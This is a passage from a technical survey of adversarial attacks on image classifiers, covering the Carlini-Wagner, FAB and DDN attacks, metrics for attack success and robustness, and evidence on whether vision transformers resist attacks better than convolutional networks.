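Carlini and Wagner took a slower route that usually finds smaller changes. Their attack is targeted at a wrong class t, and a penalty with a useful gradient replaces the requirement that the network output t. The ℓ2 version is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Z are the logits. The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, g is the amount by which the strongest other class still beats the target, and it falls to zero when the target catches up. The constant c sets how much the attack cares about the label compared with the size of the change.

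The linear model above shows the effect of c. With "dog" as the target, g equals the score s as long as s is positive. If the attack moves a distance d straight towards the boundary, the score falls to 2 − 5d, so the quantity to minimise is d² + c(2 − 5d). This is smallest at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at d = 0.25, short of the boundary at d = 0.4. It needs c = 0.16 to reach the boundary. In this model, a larger c does not move the minimum any further, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary.

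In a real network, if c is too large, the first steps of the search move toward changing the label with almost no weight on distance, and the attack can end with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that works. They used 20 rounds of binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each round ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser, for a total of 200,000 gradient computations per image. They could have used far fewer, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations.

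**Keeping pixels valid.** Clipping the image after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided it with a change of variables:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore adjust v freely and still produce a valid image.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST. With random target classes and the tanh variables, the attack succeeded on every image with either cross-entropy or the logit margin, but the mean ℓ2 change was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the margin. Two penalties based on differences between probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time, because probabilities barely change near the original image and change sharply near the boundary, whereas logits change almost linearly. The gradient of one of these penalties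 grew from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ along the way, so no single c suited the whole path.

A positive confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads all others by κ. In the linear model, κ = 1 requires a score of −1, which raises the ℓ2 distance from 0.4 to 0.6. The resulting images are no longer the nearest adversarial examples, but they are more likely to fool other models. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20.

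In the original tests, Carlini-Wagner needed clearly smaller ℓ2 changes than DeepFool, and both attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean ℓ2 change for each attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the easiest target class for Carlini-Wagner.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.32 | 0.91 |

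### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of altered pixels changes in whole steps, so an attack cannot reduce it by following a gradient. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the new label, restores the least useful pixel to its original value and freezes it there. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. On Inception v3, the untargeted ℓ0 attack changed an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels.

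The ℓ∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the largest change. Pushing that one down lets another become the largest, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change that exceeds a limit τ:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The limit starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again.

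Carlini-Wagner's reputation for strength comes mainly from its ℓ2 version, and the ℓ∞ version has much less of an advantage over simpler attacks. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class, its mean ℓ∞ change was 0.0092, while BIM with a search over budgets needed only 0.0078. Cinà and colleagues later ranked two ℓ∞ implementations of Carlini-Wagner among the worst attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5%, about the same as FGSM's.

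### The test against defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks partly to test defensive distillation, which was then one of the most promising defences. In this defence, the defender trains a network, dividing its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities, and deploys the second network with T = 1.

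Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of an earlier ℓ0 attack from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also worked against FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner traced most of this success to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their test, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1 the gradient of cross-entropy then rounds to zero, as in the cat example with its logits multiplied by 100, and attacks that rely on it fail even though adversarial examples still exist. In an earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had changed a standard attack by shrinking the logits again and making two other small modifications. The changed attack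 fooled a distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images.

Carlini and Wagner's new attacks work directly on logits and succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the mean ℓ2 change for random target classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Distillation made the attacker's task somewhat harder, and on CIFAR-10 the distance nearly doubled, to 0.60. That is still tiny, equivalent to changing every value in the image by about three grey levels. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on the distance (the correlation was −0.05), although it had sharply reduced the success of the older attack. Images made on an ordinary network with κ = 40 also fooled the distilled one almost every time. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective again, and this result remained unexplained.

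### FAB and DDN

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, linearises the decision boundaries as DeepFool does, but also pulls each step towards the original image. At each step it finds the nearest linearised boundary and computes two points on it, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, usually going slightly further to cross the true boundary. When the label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it follows the boundary to points closer and closer to the original. A short search along the line from the best result to the original image then makes the change smaller. On ImageNet, computing the boundaries of all 1,000 classes at every step would be slow, so a targeted version considers one wrong class per run.

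FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not change its result. On a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, while FAB left 0.3%. Croce and Hein also compared ℓ2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, at five budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.10% under DeepFool, 45.09% under Carlini-Wagner and 36.41% under FAB with ten starts. PGD did slightly better than FAB on a reduced version of ImageNet, where robust accuracy was 31.75% under PGD and 33.24% under FAB.

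The DDN attack separates the direction of the change from its length. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the algorithm, which takes a gradient step of fixed length and then rescales the total change to a chosen radius. The radius shrinks when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary. This removes the need to search for c. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that on MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN came within 5% of the distance that Carlini-Wagner found in 54,007 iterations.

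### Cost and output

The table compares these attacks with those from the previous section. "None" in the budget column means the attack looks for the smallest change it can find.

| Attack | Norms | Budget | Start | Loss or guide | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Fixed | Original image | Cross-entropy | Image after one step |
| BIM | ℓ∞ | Fixed | Original image | Cross-entropy | Image after last step |
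| MI-FGSM | ℓ∞ | Fixed | Original image | Cross-entropy with momentum | Image after last step |
| PGD | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Fixed | Random point in budget | Cross-entropy | Best image over all starts |
| APGD | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | Fixed | Random point in budget | Cross-entropy or DLR | Best image found |
| AutoAttack | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Fixed | Differs by attack | Four different attacks | Adversarial image if any attack succeeds |
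| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | None | Original image | Nearest linearised boundary | First adversarial image, pushed 2% further |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2, ℓ0, ℓ∞ | None | Original image or random point nearby | Size of change and logit margin | Smallest successful change |
| FAB | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | None | Original image, then random points nearby | Nearest linearised boundary | Smallest successful change |
| DDN | ℓ2 | None | Original image | Cross-entropy | Smallest successful change |

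The compute an attack needs depends mainly on how often it runs the network. A forward pass computes the logits and a backward pass computes a gradient. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes per image and used the score described earlier. They turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeds. The next table gives their ℓ2 results for three CIFAR-10 networks, with pass counts from the undefended network.

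| Attack | Forward / backward passes | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Built to obscure gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81 / 80 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 999 / 999 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| FAB | 361 / 1,620 | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| DDN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| APGD with budget search | 958 / 938 | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.8% |

DeepFool is by far the fastest attack, but the distances it finds are too large even on the undefended network. The four slower attacks find nearly equal distances on the first two networks, so a good fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets can substitute for a minimum-norm attack. On the third network, FAB almost always changed the label, but its perturbations were far larger than necessary. Badly scaled logits don't affect FAB, but some other kinds of gradient masking can.

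Researchers who compare transformers with convolutional networks often adapt these attacks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* counts a Carlini-Wagner image as a success only if it stays within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) ran the ℓ2 version on both families with at most 10 iterations for each of 10 values of c, or at most 100 in total, compared with 200,000 in the original tests. Such a short search can return distances well above the true minimum, and the error may differ between the two families.

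## How attack success is defined and measured

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each test image, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance. Both results can be expressed using d(x), the size of the smallest successful change that the attack finds for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier mislabels x from the start.

Suppose a test set has ten images, with distances of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 grey levels, and the budget ε is 4 levels. The table gives the usual measures. N is the number of images, and N_c is the number the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

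| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, C | N_c / N | 80% |
| Robust accuracy, R | (images with d > ε) / N | 40% |
| Attack success rate (ASR), all images | (images with d ≤ ε) / N | 60% |
| ASR, images first classified correctly | (images with 0 < d ≤ ε) / N_c | 50% |
| Mean distance, all images | Σd / N | 4 |
| Mean distance, images first classified correctly | Σd / N_c | 5 |
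| Median distance, all images | middle value of d | 3 |
| Median distance, images first classified correctly | middle value of d, zeros left out | 4 |

The same attack on the same classifier therefore has a success rate of 60% under the first definition and 50% under the second. Cinà and colleagues use the first, which also counts images the classifier misclassified before the attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses the second, the conditional ASR. From here on, "ASR" alone means conditional ASR.

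### Converting one measure into another

The two success rates follow from clean and robust accuracy:

ASR over all images = 1 − R

conditional ASR = (C − R) / C = 1 − R/C

They agree only if C is 100%. Some experimenters arrange this by testing only on images that the classifier gets right.

Converting a conditional ASR back to robust accuracy requires the clean accuracy, C. An ASR of 50% means a robust accuracy of 40% if C is 80%, but only 30% if C is 60%. The formulas also fail for targeted attacks, because an image misclassified as something other than the target is neither a successful attack nor a correct classification.

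The full list of distances is enough to calculate every other measure in the table. A single robust accuracy shows only whether the median distance is above or below the budget, and even that depends on which images are included.

Singh and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T has a clean accuracy of 71.60% and a robust accuracy of 44.40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Fewer than half of all images are still classified correctly under attack, so the median perturbation needed to cause an error is at most 4/255. If only the images the model first got right are counted, the median is above 4/255, because 62% of them are still classified correctly.

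### Two models that swap places

The same results include an adversarially trained ViT-S with slightly lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The test set had 5,000 images, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number of images.

| | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 3,580 (71.60%) | 3,461 (69.22%) |
| Correct under attack | 2,220 (44.40%) | 2,202 (44.04%) |
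| Lost to the attack | 1,360 | 1,259 |
| Conditional ASR | 38.0% | 36.4% |

The ConvNeXt has higher robust accuracy, but the ViT has lower conditional ASR. The ConvNeXt classifies 119 more images correctly than the ViT before the attack, but only 18 more under attack. The attack can therefore overturn most of the ConvNeXt's extra correct answers, which raises its ASR.

*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers attack success rate (ASR) because robust accuracy mixes a model's ordinary accuracy with its resistance to attack. ASR doesn't fully separate the two either. If a model learns to recognise a hundred difficult images it used to get wrong, and all of them are easy to attack, its ASR rises even though it resists attack on all the same images as before. Robust accuracy is better for measuring how often a model is correct under attack, and ASR for measuring how often an attacker can overturn a correct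 answer. A comparison of architectures should report clean accuracy along with either measure so that readers can calculate the other.

### Estimating ASR from accuracies alone

The formula (C − R)/C assumes that an image the classifier initially misclassifies can never count as correct later. This holds for robust accuracy as *RobustBench* defines it, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed changes.

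The formula doesn't hold for plain accuracy on a set of altered images, because an alteration sometimes corrects a mistake by accident. If a share g of all images goes from wrong to right, the formula gives an ASR that is too low by g/C, where C is the clean accuracy. For example, with a clean accuracy of 80% and a true ASR of 40%, 48% of all images stay correct. If another 2.5% become correct by accident, the measured accuracy is 50.5% and the formula gives an ASR of 36.9%, about 3 points too low.

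Zimmerli and colleagues measured this error on 36 image models and 19 attacks. The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points. They found that the estimate still ranked models consistently, but an error of that size could easily reverse the 1.6-point gap between the ConvNeXt and the ViT.

Their attacks were black-box alterations such as geometric masks and image corruptions, which don't follow a gradient away from the correct label. Accidental corrections should be rarer under PGD, so 3 points is not a suitable adjustment for gradient-based results.

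### Success without a limit

A minimum-norm attack with no cap on distance should succeed on every image. An ℓ∞ change of half the full pixel range can turn any photograph into the same flat grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, which is wrong for photographs of every other class. Where that label is correct, a larger change can replace the photograph with a picture of something else.

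Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% in a test with no limit on perturbation size as a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. For such tests, they recommend reporting the mean or median distance between the original and adversarial images instead. For example, distances distinguished the Carlini-Wagner attack from DeepFool on undefended networks, but success rates did not.

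The mean can mislead when an attack fails on some images, because those images have no distance. Suppose an attack on the ten images above fails on the one at 12 levels. Leaving that image out lowers the mean over the correctly classified images from 5 to 4, so the attack looks stronger because it failed. The median avoids this problem if each failure is counted as a larger distance than any success, and it stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

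The median still depends on the quality of the attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.15 with a newer attack. The network therefore looks almost three times as robust when measured with Carlini-Wagner.

### Curves of robust accuracy against budget

Plotting R(ε) for every budget gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed using these curves instead of measurements at a single budget. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve.

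Two models' robust accuracy curves can cross, in which case the choice of perturbation budget determines which model ranks as more robust. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in training method. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, calculated from the paper's error rates.

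| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at a budget of 1/255 and last among the four defences at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Yet they found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

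The shape of a curve can also reveal training tuned to the budget used in the test. For two of their models, the slope changed near the training budget, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary just beyond it. That would improve the score at that budget but give little protection against slightly larger changes.

The rankings of more recent models also change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked models with AutoAttack at different ℓ∞ budgets, and all 10 of its ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

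*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a second kind of curve, with the number of attack iterations on the horizontal axis. If one defence's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's only after 100, the attacker needs more computation to defeat the second.

### The area under the curve

The area under a curve summarises it in one number. Each of the N images adds 1/N to the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's distance d, so the area is Σd/N, the mean distance over all images. Images misclassified before the attack have a distance of zero. If the curve stops at a largest budget ε_max, every longer distance counts as ε_max.

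*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which tests cybersecurity classifiers, divides the area by ε_max to get the average accuracy over the range:

index = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max R(ε) dε

One of the larger ConvNeXt models from Singh and colleagues has a published accuracy at five ℓ∞ budgets.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | ASR, all images | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 24.1% | 0% |
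| 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 11.9% |
| 4/255 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 26.1% |
| 6/255 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 42.3% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 69.6% | 59.9% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an index of 55.0% for ε_max = 8/255 and 66.5% for ε_max = 4/255, so two indices are comparable only if they use the same ε_max. The median distance is about 5 grey levels over all images and about 7 over the images classified correctly before the attack. The mean distance is unknown because the curve ends while 30% of the images are still classified correctly.

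Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against comparing the areas under the curves of models with different clean accuracy, since a curve that starts higher has more area beneath it. Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for this, but the result has the same weakness as conditional ASR. *Adversarial Frontiers* instead ranks defences by how far their curves fall below the best robust accuracy that any model in the group reaches at each budget. This avoids choosing one reference budget, but a model's score depends on which other models are in the group.

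### AttackBench

AttackBench also uses these measures to compare attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They report 815 experiments, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs they itemise add up to 650. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with and without defences. Only one of the nine comes from a paper about vision transformers, so the ranking of attacks may not apply to vision transformers.

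To make the comparison fair, Cinà and colleagues wrapped each network in code that counted forward and backward passes. After 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returned a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack could make no further progress. It also recorded the smallest successful change, because some implementations return only their last attempt. Fixed-budget attacks had to share the 2,000 passes among ten trial perturbation budgets. The search doubled the budget after a failure or halved it after a success, then narrowed the range by binary search.

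The optimality score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which has the shortest distance that any implementation found for each image:

score = (C·ε₀ − A) / (C·ε₀ − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the best attack's curve, both measured from 0 to ε₀, the budget at which the best attack's curve reaches zero. An attack that finds no adversarial examples should score 0%. The global score is the average over the networks.

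If the ten distances from the start of this section are the best results, ε₀ is 12 and A* is 4. An attack whose distances are all 25% too long has an area of 4.7, because the longest distance counts only up to 12. Its score is (9.6 − 4.7)/(9.6 − 4) = 87.5%. If the hardest image were at 24 levels instead of 12, the same attack would score 95%. Because the hardest image sets the scale, an attack can score high despite a sizeable error in its distances.

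The table shows the best attack in each norm by global score. σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack designed for ℓ0, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm variant of gradient descent that works in all four norms.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

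Nearly all the high-ranking attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its raw size doesn't determine the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks would still find shorter distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks by dividing a total number of passes among them, repeatedly choosing the addition that improves the score most per pass. In ℓ2, its combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

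**Differences between implementations.** On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 version of BIM scored 95% in the Foolbox library and 0.7% in the ART library. Their unlimited success rates were much closer, at 100% and 93.2%. APGD under ℓ1 averaged 90.9% in its original code but only about 26% in ART. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. Its low score partly reflects the 2,000-pass limit, and it might do much better with more computation. The limit also held back Carlini-Wagner, which usually runs for far more iterations.

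**Programming errors.** Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, but they describe only three crashes and one missing feature:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if its starting points don't fool the network on every image.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, crashes in Foolbox during the projection step.
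- Only the AdvLib library lets fixed-budget attacks use a different budget for each image.

In the detailed results, TorchAttacks' ℓ2 version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. It still had a success rate of 5.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 61% on a network with a certified defence. These appear to be the images that the networks misclassified without any attack, which the all-images definition counts as successes. Its optimality score on the undefended network was 66.2%, although the formula should give 0%, so the scores of attacks with low success rates are hard to trust.

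### Sampling error

Attacks on large networks are slow, so experimenters often test on a sample of images. If p is the true share and n the number of images, a rough 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images, ±1.4 with 5,000 and ±1.0 with 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. A two-point gap between a transformer and a convolutional network could easily be chance in a test on 1,000 images. Conditional attack success rate (ASR) has a slightly wider interval because it excludes images the model misclassified before the attack.

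The ranking of the ConvNeXt-T and the ViT-S is uncertain on both robust accuracy and ASR. The models differ by 0.4 points in robust accuracy and 1.6 points in ASR, but the margins of error would be 2.0 and 2.3 points if each model had been tested on its own random sample of 5,000 images.

However, both models were tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. The uncertainty in the robust accuracy gap depends on how many images only one model classifies correctly. If there are m of these among n images, the interval for the gap is roughly ±1.96√m/n. With 1,000 among 5,000, that is ±1.2 points. The ConvNeXt's lead of 18 images would be distinguishable from chance only if m were less than about 85, which is unlikely for such different networks.

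A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct for a weak attack.

The same arithmetic applies to small improvements in defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that a new final layer raises the robust accuracy of four existing ImageNet models by 1.5 to 2.7 points on 5,000 images, or about 75 to 135 images. The smaller gains are within the margin of error for two independent samples. But each improved model shares most of its network with the original, so the two may disagree on few images, which would make the gains more reliable than that margin suggests. Counting the images that only one of the two models classifies correctly would show whether this is the case.

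## The case that transformers are more robust

In 2021 and 2022, soon after ViT appeared, several research groups attacked both kinds of classifier and independently concluded that transformers resist gradient-based attacks better than convolutional networks. The evidence comes mainly from classifiers trained without adversarial examples, so it concerns the robustness of undefended models.

The boldest claim for transformers comes from medicine. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) describe vision transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" than convolutional networks, and therefore recommend that pathologists build their AI systems on transformers.

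### The gap at very small budgets

In their main tests, Shao and colleagues attacked 20 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images each. They used 40-step PGD and AutoAttack, at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 (about 0.26 to 2.6 grey levels). The table gives robust accuracy for three plain ViTs and four convolutional networks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
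|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 8.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7% | 35.4% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d, a ResNet-50 with grouped convolutions, have the same clean accuracy, but under AutoAttack ViT-S/16 keeps 48.1% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d keeps 13.2%. The attack succeeds on about 38% of the images that ViT-S/16 originally classified correctly, compared with about 83% for ResNet50-32x4d. Neither clean accuracy nor chance can explain a gap this large. However, the gap exists only at tiny perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.01, AutoAttack reduces every model in the table to 0.0% accuracy.

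*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap with different images. The test set came from a 2017 adversarial attack competition. An earlier workshop paper, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues), gives its size as 1,000 images from 430 classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 grey levels, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of all images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. Among the images each model classified correctly before the attack, the rates were about 60% and 85%.

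The definition of success rate matters more at 0.1 levels, where Benz and colleagues found that some transformers did worse than convolutional networks. The attack success rate was 44.9% against a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% against ResNet-50. But the ViT's clean accuracy was only 79.2%, compared with 93.0% for the ResNet. Among images each model classified correctly before the attack, the success rates are 30.4% and 31.0%, so the apparent reversal comes from errors the ViT made without any attack.

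On the ImageNet validation set, with 50 images per class, the ViTs also had higher accuracy than the ResNets under PGD in more than 945 of the 1,000 classes. Their lead was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Shao and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned ViT and a WideResNet, a convolutional network with more filters per layer. Under 10-step PGD with a budget of 0.003, the ViT had 62.4% accuracy and the WideResNet had 59.2%.

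Shao and colleagues also checked whether they had run PGD for too few steps on transformers. They ran it for more steps on ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18, and the loss levelled off for both, at a much lower value for the ViT. This rules out too few steps as the explanation, though a search can also level off at a poor solution. The AutoAttack results are stronger evidence on this point.

### Pre-training and model size

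The three ViTs in the table were pre-trained on 14 million images before their final training on ImageNet, while the four convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet. If the extra images explained the gap, pre-training should help convolutional networks too. Shao and colleagues tested two that were pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, their accuracy was 6.5% and 8.1%, lower than ResNet50-32x4d's 13.2%. More parameters did not reliably help either, as ViT-S/16 did better than the larger ViT-B/16.

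Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran a similar control on a medical task. They trained a ResNet and a ViT to distinguish three types of kidney cancer in microscope images. On clean images from a different hospital, the two had almost the same area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect), 0.960 for the ResNet and 0.958 for the ViT. Under the strongest of three small PGD attacks, the ResNet's score fell to 0.429 and the ViT's to 0.827. They then added BiT, a convolutional network similar to the ResNet but with more parameters and more pre-training. The next table shows the share of 450 image tiles on which AutoAttack succeeded.

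| ℓ∞ budget | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 13.6% | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.00075 | 33.1% | 44.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.0015 | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

BiT was easier to fool than the ResNet, despite being larger and having more pre-training. This is good evidence that size and the amount of pre-training don't explain the ViT's advantage, although BiT and the ViT also differ in how they were trained. But "orders of magnitude" exaggerates that advantage. At the three small budgets, none above 0.4 grey levels, the attack succeeded between 3.7 and 6.8 times as often on the ResNet as on the ViT. At a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, the ViT no longer had an advantage.

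### Convolutional front ends and sharpness-aware training

If attention makes a model robust, adding convolutional parts to a transformer should weaken it. Shao and colleagues found this pattern in several hybrids. ViT-B/16-Res, which feeds a ResNet's output into a ViT, had a clean accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 75.7% for the plain ViT-B/16. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 27.7%, while the plain ViT's fell to 39.8%.

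T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before the main attention layers so the network learns local structure such as edges. The 14-layer version kept 12.9%, and the 24-layer version kept 20.8%. Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that a higher proportion of transformer layers improves robustness. They attributed the general pattern to the fine, high-frequency detail that convolutional parts help a network learn.

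Four Swin models kept between 2.4% and 7.9% accuracy under attack, less than ResNet50-32x4d. Shao and colleagues class Swin as a hybrid, so this result doesn't contradict their conclusion about transformers, but if Swin counts as a transformer, the conclusion holds only for plain ViTs.

The highest score came from training a ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), on ImageNet alone and without strong distortion of the training images. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights shift slightly. At each step, it finds a nearby set of weights with a higher loss and then reduces that loss. The model kept 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 and 26.0% at 0.003.

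Shao and colleagues compare this 59.8% with a maximum of 16.7% for convolutional networks, but that overstates the transformers' lead. The 16.7% is from VGG16, an old convolutional design, and leaves out SEResNet50, which scored 21.6%. SEResNet50 is a ResNet with small added blocks that reweight its feature maps. Shao and colleagues regard this as a form of attention, yet they list the network among their convolutional baselines. They also tested no convolutional network trained with SAM. Comparing ViT-S/16 with SEResNet50 is fairer, and the transformer still leads by a wide margin, 48.1% to 21.6%.

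### Certified robustness

Every result so far depends on an attack that might have missed something. Shao and colleagues therefore also compared the families with randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee that no attack can break. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the leading class wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

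R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, as in their tests, an 80% to 20% vote guarantees a radius of about 0.21. The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, because the vote shares are estimates from a sample.

Ordinary classifiers handle such noise badly, so Shao and colleagues trained a separate denoising network for each model and put it in front of the classifier. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the combined system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

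| Model | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 63.2% | 50.4% | 35.6% |
| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
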